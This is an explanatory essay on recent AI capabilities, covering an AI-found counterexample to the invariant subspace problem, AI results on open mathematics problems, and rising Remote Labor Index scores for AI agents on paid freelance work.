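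The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. Rotating a ball is a simple analogue in three dimensions. Every point on the axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page counterexample in a paper signed by Claude. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

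Most of AI's results on prominent open problems in mathematics are general proofs, so its success doesn't come mainly from trying huge numbers of examples until one breaks a conjecture, which would take persistence but little planning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%. A counterexample can also require a long argument to show that it works.

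Models that lose count of a row of letters can still prove such theorems, partly because mistakes matter differently in the two kinds of test. In the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong move in the final list means failure. In mathematics, a person or a model can discard a hundred failed attempts and publish the one that worked. OpenAI's model failed to fully solve 94% of the problems, but those failures don't invalidate its solutions to the rest.

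### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on longer practical work, using freelance projects that clients paid for. It counts how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a top score of 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

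The best agent still fails on most projects, so these systems are far from matching professionals overall. But the top score rose sixteenfold in about a year, so the earlier low scores did not reflect a fixed limit. Together with the mathematics, these scores refute the claim that current AI systems can't do work that needs planning and revision. Critics can still argue that the systems are inefficient, or that they do much worse on work that is hard to check.

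We can't tell from the scores what made the difference, because over the same period developers improved pretraining, extended reinforcement learning, and gave models better notes and more helpers. OpenAI reportedly also added loops to Astra. Pushkin and Abbé did isolate one cause in the checkers experiment, by leaving o4-mini unchanged and improving only the software around it. OpenAI's single-agent results show that a model can solve open problems without a large team of agents, but they don't separate the effects of training, architecture and context management. To separate them, a laboratory would have to rerun the same problems, removing the loops, the saved notes or the later training one at a time.
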